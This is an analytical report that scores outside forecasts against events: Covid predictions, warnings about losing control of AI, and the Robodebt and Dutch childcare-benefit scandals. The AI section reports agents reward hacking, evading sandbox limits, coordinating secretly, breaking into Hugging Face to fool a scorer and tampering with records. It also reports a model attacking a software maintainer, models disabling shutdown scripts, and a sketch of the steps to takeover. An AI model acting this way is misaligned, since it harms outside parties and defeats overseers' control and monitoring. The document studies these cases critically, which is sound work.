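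Norman and colleagues argued that early figures would understate how contagious the virus was, because a few infected people infect very many others. Suppose that one carrier in 100 infects 100 people and the rest infect one each. The true average is about two, but a sample of 20 carriers has an 82% chance of containing no superspreader, and would then give an average of one. They added that air travel had made past outbreaks a poor guide to how fast the virus would spread, and that temperature checks at airports might fail if people without symptoms could pass it on. Since nobody yet knew these things, they wanted governments to restrict movement first and learn the details later.

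They were right about the speed. By 11 March the virus had reached 114 countries and killed 4,000 people. Superspreading and infection from people without symptoms both turned out to matter. They also expected early death rates to be too low, because deaths lag behind cases. That lag was real, but doctors were also missing mild cases, which had a larger effect in the other direction. Six of the first 41 patients died, or 15%, but the rate fell to 3% and then 2% as testing widened, according to Evidence Aid's *How worried should we be about the Novel Coronavirus?*

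It is harder to give them credit for judging this virus well. Three days earlier, Chatham House's *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) had also stressed how much was unknown, under the subtitle "Concern Is Warranted, Panic Is Not". The note differed mainly in its demands, and its rule would require restrictions in almost any outbreak of a little-known disease, including the swine flu of 1976. Its authors accepted the cost of acting on false alarms because they thought that repeated exposure to such risks would eventually "cost everything". That may be sound policy if the restrictions are short and cheap, but they did not estimate the cost.

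The later record also doesn't settle how well early restrictions work. Japan combined strict border controls with contact tracing and early precautions against airborne spread, and had far fewer deaths than Western countries but more than Taiwan. Because Japan used these measures together, its results don't show how much the border controls contributed.

### Levitt's and Epstein's forecasts

Michael Levitt, a Stanford biophysicist who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was right at first. He noticed that China had 46 new deaths on 31 January, up from 42 the day before, and concluded that growth was slowing. About three weeks later he predicted that China would end up with around 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths. By 16 March it had counted 80,298 cases and 3,245 deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why this Nobel laureate predicts a quicker coronavirus recovery* (2020).

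Levitt then saw similar signs of slowing elsewhere and told the newspaper that "we're going to be fine". He told Israel's prime minister that he would be surprised if the country had ten deaths. On 25 July he predicted that the American epidemic would be over in four weeks, with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. He defined "over" as a week in which deaths from all causes were back to normal. After the deadline he told UnHerd that weekly deaths were still about 5,000 above the usual 55,000. Times Higher Education's *‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt* (2023) reported that the official American toll had reached 1.1 million, more than six times his limit.

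Levitt's method extended a slowing curve into the future, which works only if whatever is slowing it continues. China had restricted the movement of tens of millions of people. Loren Miller, an infectious-disease physician, told the Los Angeles Times in March that China had "nipped it in the bud" and that nobody knew whether the United States had done the same. Levitt supported social distancing at that point, but he couldn't infer from a curve of daily cases how long Americans would keep it up.

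Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, published a much lower forecast on 16 March. Law&Crime's *Law Prof's Optimistic COVID-19 Death Toll Prediction Circulated Through the White House* reports that he expected fewer than 50,000 deaths worldwide and about 500 in the United States, and that American deaths passed 500 a week later. On 24 March he raised the American figure to 5,000 and called the first one "a stupid gaffe", according to Reason's *Richard Epstein Cops to a 'Stupid Gaffe' in Controversial Coronavirus Essay*. American deaths had reached 9,655 by 6 April. Legal Planet's *Richard Epstein Strikes Again* (2020) noted that they had reached 50,000, his original limit for the whole world, by 23 April.

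Epstein argued that deadly strains tend to kill people before they can infect others, so milder strains take over once people become careful. He also expected people to protect themselves without government orders. He had a point about behaviour, but in China the average number of people each carrier infected fell from 2.4 to 0.99 only after the kind of lockdown he opposed. He had no firm idea how fast a virus weakens. "It could be a week. It could be a month. It could be longer," he said in an interview quoted in The Nation's *All the President's Crackpots*.

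### What an official could have seen at the time

| Claim | Did the training cover the disputed step? | Was there a testable mechanism? | What did critics answer? | Did the claimants correct errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne spread (right) | Yes | Yes | Mostly the argument | Little to correct |
| January note (largely right) | Partly | Partly, with no numbers or dates | Unclear | Unclear |
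| Levitt (right on China, then wrong) | Partly | A dated forecast but a weak mechanism | Mostly the argument | Partly |
| Epstein (wrong) | No | Yes, but with no timescale | Both argument and credentials | The number but not the theory |
| Hospital specialists (wrong) | Partly | Yes | Mostly the argument | Unclear |

Training looks like the most useful of these features, if officials first work out which step is in dispute. Hospital specialists knew more than Morawska about treating patients, but the dispute was about how small particles move through air. But training doesn't distinguish the January note from Levitt's forecasts, because both came from people who were good at mathematical modelling and had not made their careers in epidemiology.

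A testable mechanism helped people find errors sooner, but it didn't distinguish true claims from false ones. Epstein had one, and he said in a New Yorker interview, quoted by Boing Boing (2020), that "a continuing explosion of deaths" would count against him. An official who wrote that down in March could have stopped relying on the forecast in April. Levitt's success in China counted in his favour, but it was only one success, in a country whose response few others copied.

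The behaviour of critics was a poor guide. One legal editor asked for law professors to "stop LARPing as epidemiologists", meaning playing at the job, and Epstein complained that people attacked his numbers and ignored his argument. He was still wrong. Morawska's opponents offered clinical data, and they were wrong too. On 27 March an opinion piece in The Japan Times (2020) warned against "entertaining amateurism", partly because the real experts were honest enough to admit uncertainty. The WHO's confident tweet came the next day. (The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later found groupthink in the advice behind Britain's pandemic planning.)

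Corrections come too late to help with a first decision, and they can be partial. In his revised essay for the Hoover Institution (2020), Epstein retracted his numbers but called them "in no way essential" to his main point. He still dismissed forecasts of a million American deaths, a total the country later passed. Levitt conceded that he was "certainly wrong" about Israel and should have given a range for the United States, but in the same interview he predicted no serious winter wave, and a deadly one followed. The WHO was also slow to correct itself, taking almost 21 months after its tweet to state plainly that the virus was airborne.

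Four outsiders are far too few to show that any of these features is a reliable sign. If each answer were a coin toss, a given feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of being "yes" for both outsiders who were right and "no" for both who were wrong. The chance that at least one of the four features would fit that pattern is about 23%. None of them fits it here unless "partly" is read generously, and anyone filling in the table already knows who turned out to be right, which could bias the answers.

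Using Covid as the example also biases the comparison. Both outside claims that proved right were alarms, and the ones that proved wrong were reassurances, but almost any alarm looks wise after a hazard as severe as Covid. In the 1976 swine flu scare, the outsiders who thought the danger was exaggerated were right about the virus. Scored forecasts from specialists and the public are a fairer test, because forecasters commit to their predictions before anyone knows the outcome.

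## Outside warnings about losing control of AI, scored against events

Writers have warned since 1960 that people could lose control of intelligent machines, so some of their claims are old enough to check. Hardly any came with a probability, so nobody can measure how well calibrated these writers were. But an official can ask whether events have supported each claim, contradicted it or not tested it yet. Officials have to judge the claims separately because several of these writers were right about one thing and badly wrong about another.

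### Machines that pursue the wrong goal

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might act too fast for anyone to stop it, so people had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine built to win a war game. If the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the country. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns.

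It is debatable whether Wiener was an outsider. He founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* calls him a pioneer of AI. But John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, later said he did so partly to keep the new field separate from cybernetics.

Arthur Samuel, a specialist at IBM whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", as quoted by Today in Science History. Samuel didn't change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised an earlier Wiener paper as level-headed and regretted the later "obsession with the dangers of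 automation".

Small examples of what Wiener described have been common for at least a decade. In one, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its makers didn't intend. A large example came in July 2026.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI was testing several models on a very hard set of hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than in the versions its customers use. It meant each agent (a copy of a model working on one exercise) to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research,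 an AI safety nonprofit that investigated the incident with METR. He counted about 1,200 agents using an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents' reasons for the break-in matter most in assessing Wiener's claim. Within hours, they had found a general way to cheat, so they already had the answers. But they had read that a scoring program might reject answers obtained by cheating, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores, whereas Wiener's war machine did win on points.

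Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls this a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at a task in unintended ways. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who wrote it, has warned about AI for years and has an interest in describing the incident this way. But OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, also lists this behavior, known as reward hacking, as a main cause.

Part of Samuel's reply is still defensible. OpenAI found that a training run that fed into the main model rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. In that sense, the model produced nothing that OpenAI hadn't put into it. But OpenAI didn't specify the cheating in advance or know how far it had gone, so Samuel's principle can be true without reassuring officials.

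Wiener's fable fits less well in another respect. The apprentice's broom doesn't understand what the boy wants, whereas one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and kept going. Others read the message board and refused to take part. In a similar case that month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks didn't fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. If models can recognise the intended goal and still not follow it, stating the goal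 more clearly, which is roughly what Wiener advised, may not be enough.

He was also only partly right about speed. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says its existing system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. One internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, and the managers who dealt with a related fault in July didn't know what it meant. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said instead that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", which fits the events of July 2026 rather better.

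Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, objected that talk of AI "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model. He is right that the blame belongs with OpenAI. It chose the safeguards, and it later found that its models were over 100 times less prone to attack infrastructure in these exercises when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools. But the company's mistakes support Wiener's claim, because he was warning about designers who start a machine without checking what they have asked for.

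### Seeking resources and resisting shutdown

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. A machine told to calculate digits of pi and one told to cure a disease would both do better with more computing power, and neither would finish if someone switched it off. Bostrom therefore expected capable systems with almost any goal to gather resources, protect themselves and prevent changes to their goals. Steve Omohundro had made much the same case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), writing that a chess-playing robot designed without special precautions would resist being turned off and "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". Omohundro was a computer scientist with years of work in machine learning, so only Bostrom's version is an outside warning.

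Many specialists thought this too remote to argue about. Those who engaged often said that a wish to survive or dominate comes from evolution and that nobody would build it into a machine. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made this objection for years. It partly misses Bostrom's point, since he never supposed that anyone would build in such a wish.

Some of the July agents did go after resources. OpenAI says they stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. To that extent, Omohundro's warning about breaking into other machines has come true.

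The evidence on shutdown is mixed. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models had disabled a script meant to shut them down in the middle of a task. In July 2026, agents volunteered to end their own runs early, at the risk of failing, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes agents pressing one another to make such sacrifices. Bostrom's argument is consistent with this, because an agent whose goal is the group's success does not need to survive itself. But the argument is harder to test than it first looks, because it can explain both resisting shutdown and volunteering for it.

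Nobody has shown that the agents behaved this way for Bostrom's reason, either. He expected agents to work out that resources are useful for reaching their goals. OpenAI thinks the agents collaborated because it had trained models to work in teams, which would make the collaboration a learned habit applied in the wrong place. The difference matters to officials because more careful training could remove a habit, while the incentive Bostrom described would return with every new goal.

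Earlier incidents add less evidence than they seem to. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos had escaped a sealed test environment and emailed a researcher (Fortune, 2026). The researchers had told it to try, so the episode shows what the model could do, but not what it would have done unprompted. In May, OpenAI disclosed a more informative case, in which one of its models got around its restrictions to post results on a public website instead of an internal channel.

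### When it would happen

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, wrote the best-known early forecast. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes his 1965 forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

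In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. Nobody built one, and he was wrong by at least a quarter of a century. Specialists at the time did no better. In the same year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both predictions are listed on an anonymous website that collects only failed and open predictions, so it can't show whether insiders or outsiders were wrong more often.

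Specialists seem to have paid little attention to the rest of Good's argument, and he thought it curious that people so rarely made the point outside science fiction. The press tended to treat the subject as an ancient myth. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein. Good himself wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early. His paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on it, and jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thinks he feared that people would otherwise destroy themselves. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good later suspected "survival" should have been "extinction". An official who accepted Good's mechanism in 1965 would also have taken from him a wrong date and a demand to build the machine early, which Good came to regret.

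Fifty years later most specialists leaned the other way. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil superintelligent robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He called the worry a distraction from problems such as lost jobs.

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom had defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 said never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. As Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell soon pointed out there, he had asked the fellows when superintelligence would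 come, not whether it would be dangerous.

The fellows' ten-year period ended in September 2026, and they were right by Bostrom's definition, because AI still doesn't greatly outperform the best people in practically every field. The forecast of the 54 fellows who said more than 25 years can't be confirmed until 2041.

The US government sided with the specialists. In October 2016 a committee of the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with what it called a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI, able to match people across all intellectual tasks, was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about general AI "should have little impact on current policy". The committee thought the best way to prepare was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems.

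That view was reasonable in 2016, and the advice to start with existing problems was sound. "At least decades" can't be counted wrong before 2036. The mistake was to assume, as Ng did, that loss of control would be a problem only once machines were far more capable than people. In July 2026 agents that fell well short of superintelligence got out of their test environment and attacked another company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests. The committee was right that nobody needed to plan for superintelligence by 2026, but anyone who took "little impact" to cover AI systems escaping human control had less than ten years to prepare.

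### A sudden jump, a small team and a different design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, set out his expectations most fully in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to leap ahead in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", with its system improving itself until it far outclassed everything else on Earth. He thought a small project might get there first, and for years his own institute hoped to be that project. He also expected the breakthrough to come from people who understood how intelligence works, and scorned the idea that a big enough neural network might produce it without its builders understanding why.

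Hanson replied that improvements would come from many places and that companies would copy and buy them from each other, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

Hanson has been closer to the truth so far. Several large companies have overtaken one another for years, with models that improved in steps. The leading developers have thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Their systems are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and nobody fully understands how they work. Yudkowsky was wrong about the team and the design. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was "a bit smarter than I thought this technology was going to scale to". The leap hasn't happened, though he could reasonably say that it still might, once AI does most AI research.

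Yudkowsky has also made at least one dated prediction. According to Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The review adds that someone can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger "and still be right". That is true, but a missed date like this is a good reason to give the next one less weight.

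Yudkowsky was wrong about how AI would be designed, and his argument has since changed. He used to worry that a designer might write down the wrong goal, but now argues that companies grow their systems through training and can't write a goal into them. The newer argument may well be better, and the July incidents fit it. But he formed it after seeing how modern AI works, so its record covers a few years rather than decades. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, conceded that he had not seen as far ahead as Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. That concession seems fair about the general direction but much too generous about the details.

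### AI 2027 against the calendar

Most of these claims are too vague to grade closely, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It describes month by month how companies might automate AI research and reach superintelligence, with numbers for test scores, revenue and computing power. Its authors include a former OpenAI forecaster and a psychiatrist, so it is partly an outside forecast.

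Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that after the first year, measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. In July they revised the figure to about 75%. They judged most of the predictions without numbers, such as the arrival of unreliable AI assistants that few people used, to be on schedule.

Individual results varied widely around the average. The best score on a standard programming test, which began at 72%, was forecast to reach 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was forecast at $18 billion and came to about $20 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. The length of programming task that AI can complete grew at either 104% or 66% of the forecast pace, depending on whether one uses the forecast's model or its originally published graph, which contained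 an error.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, each year in the scenario takes about a year and a half. The scenario began in April 2025 and put the progress from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027. The authors calculated that the slower pace moves that period to between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would make the period later still.

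Then the estimate moved the other way. In November METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think AI will probably outperform the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

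AI is measurably speeding up the design of better AI, as Good said it would. But less than three months earlier, the forecasting group had put the chance of such an acceleration at under 4%, even in the most aggressive of its own model forecasts. After such a surprise, the group's next forecast should probably have wide margins in both directions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but not the conclusions the forecasters drew from it. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer usually grant that this speedup will happen, but say that a shortage of data from other kinds of work will then hold AI back. METR's evidence doesn't show whether it will. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the acceleration comes from companies having more computing power for experiments.

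### The extinction claim

The strongest warning is that AI will kill everyone. *The Problem*, from Yudkowsky's institute (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that such a capable system with the wrong goals would be lethal. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no event can yet confirm or refute this conclusion.

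The July incidents bear on the third step because they show that a leading company, despite strong reasons to avoid it, trained models that pursued something the company didn't want. They provide much less evidence on the fourth. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* listed three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The July incidents offer some evidence on the first question and very little on the other two.

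Cotra went further than most, writing that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was judging how many agents took part, how well they cooperated and how ambitious they were, not estimating a probability. To go the rest of the way, she wrote, agents would have to run secretly inside the company for a long time, draw in newer models, disable the systems meant to catch them, and gain control of AI development before they could seize power outside the company. She expects agents to be able to take the first of these steps within about six months.

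Some evidence counts against treating what happened in July as a rehearsal for this. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI reports that they got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests. Cotra replies that the agents tampered with records to fool the scoring program, and could have directed the same effort at human investigators.

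Likelihood ratios help show how far an official's estimate should move. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official had put the chance of permanently losing control of AI at 5%. Suppose also that an incident like July's was 90% likely by now if AI is heading toward that outcome, and 45% likely if it isn't, because a careless test could produce one anyway. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the estimate from 5% to about 9.5%. That is a large change for an event of this size, but the new estimate is still far below the confidence of the book's title.

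On the first anniversary of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's events, from Mythos's hacking ability in the spring to the break-ins of the summer. They complained that OpenAI had been only partly open in July and that the public learned in August how much worse things were. Their chronology broadly matches OpenAI's. They also repeated a description of the agents as a series of secret "civilizations", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of agents that blocked each other's work. They were also judging their own warnings, on a page that offers readers 1,000 free copies of the book. An official should use the review as a list of events to look up.

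Critics had complained that the book contained little to check. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found that it didn't fully explain some of its premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that it relied on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. All three have a commercial interest, since they work at a company that helps automate jobs with AI, but the objection is fair. The book sets no date for its central claim and names no early sign that would count against it.

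Soares has since come closer to giving a date. In October he said it was more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. This is a clearer forecast than the book's title, but people can only ever score a forecast of extinction as wrong, because no one would be left to score it if it came true.

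### Outsiders who said not to worry

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is probably the best-known outsider on the reassuring side. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), he distinguishes ordinary AI safety from predictions of doom and attacks the predictions. His main target is the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence cures most diseases, waits, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker finds it incredible that Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

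Pinker's disbelief is reasonable if it is aimed at the story. Every added detail makes a story less likely, and events are very unlikely to match this one down to the year and the weapon. But Alexander's odds cover every way in which AI could kill everyone. Pinker also remarks that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, is about six weeks away. That was the most likely year for building AI as capable as people, and the killing in the passage he quotes happens three years later. If 2027 passes without such AI, that will count against the forecast of rapid progress but will not settle the extinction claim.

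Pinker's older argument is easier to score. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he mocked the idea of a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but so stupid that it would cause havoc by misunderstanding its instructions. He was right that capable systems would understand what people want. The agents in July mostly did, but some of them attacked anyway, a possibility his argument leaves out. He also reassured readers that engineers test a technology before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. OpenAI was testing, and it tightened its safeguards afterwards, but the harm to Hugging Face happened during the test.

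Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, argues that AI is mostly hype and that the companies behind it are in decline. If he is right, there is little to fear from what they build next. The programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, which examines one talk from November 2024 in detail. In that talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft had turned to AI because they no longer knew how to grow.

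| Company | Revenue in 2023 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth over the two years | Growth in the first half of 2026, year on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | 49% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | 31% | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | 34% | 18% |

Luu accepts that a company could be dying without having died yet, but he finds Zitron's reasoning wrong as well as his conclusions. Zitron's evidence about Meta was an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, and Meta's own figures show no lasting fall. Luu says he has no strong position on AI and no special financial interest in it, and in 2022 he found that well-known futurists had mostly been wrong too. His test shows that Zitron misjudged three businesses that make most of their money from advertising and software, but whether an AI company thrives or goes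 bankrupt doesn't settle whether its models are safe.

### Mechanism, timing and route

Each claim has up to three parts that events can test separately: the mechanism, the timing, and the route (who would build the system and what kind it would be).

| Claim | Mechanism | Timing | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Right | No date | Partly right: models often understand the goal they ignore |
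| Good, 1965 | Partly right: AI speeds up AI research | Wrong | Not specified |
| Omohundro, 2008, and Bostrom, 2014 | Right on resources, unclear on shutdown | No date | Cause of the behaviour unclear |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | No sudden jump so far | No firm date | Wrong on the team and the design |
| Ng, 2015, and the US report, 2016 | Wrong that control problems would wait for far more capable AI | Not yet due | Not specified |
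| AI fellows, 2016 | Not asked | Right for the first ten years | Not asked |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Mostly right so far | Too fast at first, now unclear | Right so far |
| Pinker, 2018 | Half right | No date | Not specified |
| Zitron, 2024 | Wrong | Wrong so far | Not specified |

The outside warnings were most accurate about how control of AI could be lost. Those that gave dates did badly on timing, and Yudkowsky poorly predicted how advanced AI would be developed. The specialists of 2016 predicted timing better than Good or Simon had, but they and the government were too reassured by their forecasts.

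Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021 before he joined OpenAI, shows a similar split. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), Cleo Nardo finds that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but that his forecasts about politics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo thinks AI's course will increasingly depend on politics and the economy, which would make a good technical record less useful.

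An official shouldn't rely too heavily on this pattern. Warnings that describe a mechanism but give no date have an unfair advantage, because an event that hasn't happened yet still might. People still read Wiener and Bostrom partly because later events fit their warnings, and there may be dozens of forgotten mechanisms from the same years that came to nothing. The July incidents also account for most of the "right" entries in the second column, so several of those scores depend on what happened at one company in one month.

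Even so, the pattern suggests that when an outsider describes a specific way AI could go wrong, a ministry can ask engineers to look for small examples of it now, without waiting to agree on a date. If the outsider proves right about the mechanism, that should add very little to the ministry's confidence in the predicted date or catastrophe.

Some of the predictions can be checked once their dates pass. Cotra's six months end around February 2027, and the *AI 2027* team's new forecast comes due at the end of that year. Soares's ten years end in October 2036, exactly two decades after the US report said "at least decades."

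## Outside warnings about algorithms in welfare, courts, elections and jobs

Warnings of everyday harm are easier to check than warnings about losing control of AI, because inquiries have examined several cases in detail. In Australia and the Netherlands, the government ran the system, so claimants had to complain to the office that had made the mistake.

### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using an automated process to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the process took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight.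 If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that their reports were correct, and it demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies and claims benefits for the other half. That is A$13,000 for the year, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The student truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but averaging would add A$500 of unreported income to each of those 13 fortnights. Peter Whiteford examined averaging for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, he noted that students were especially likely to get wrong results because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

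The earliest warning came from inside the government in 2014, when the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016, claimants, welfare groups and lawyers were complaining in public. Tribunal members also rejected averaging in many individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions and that the department bring important ones to senior officials' attention.

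In January 2017 the department paused the process to fix some of the problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April that the scheme was operating lawfully, so the department restarted it. The Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman. So anyone who relied on the Ombudsman's conclusion was relying on evidence from the departments under investigation.

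The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of it were unlawful. That was almost three years after the public criticism and about five years after the first legal advice. By then the department had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to the parliamentary report *Accountability and justice*. The government cancelled the debts and promised to return the money.

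Claimants couldn't know how many other debts were wrong, but officials didn't need the total to find the fault. The department used the same calculation for everyone, so the cases of a few seasonal workers were enough to show that it gave wrong results. Older alarms suggest that a campaigner's warning has about a 40% chance of being right. An official who gave the first complaints only those odds could still have checked them in an afternoon.

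### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a benefit towards childcare and expected them to pay the rest. According to NL Times' *Parents faced unprecedented injustice* (2020), it treated parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their benefits if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year and the benefit covered €10,000, but the parents could prove they had paid only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate correction would be about €200, but the tax office could demand the whole €10,000.

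The office made this worse from 2013 by using a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Machine learning therefore affected who came under suspicion, but the ruinous bills came from a rule that officials could have applied without a computer.

Parents and their lawyers complained for years. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax office advised it to compensate a group of them, and that August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on 232 families. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL then uncovered much of the rest. The country's highest administrative court kept upholding the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. An official who took the parents' defeats in court as proof that they had no case would have been wrong.

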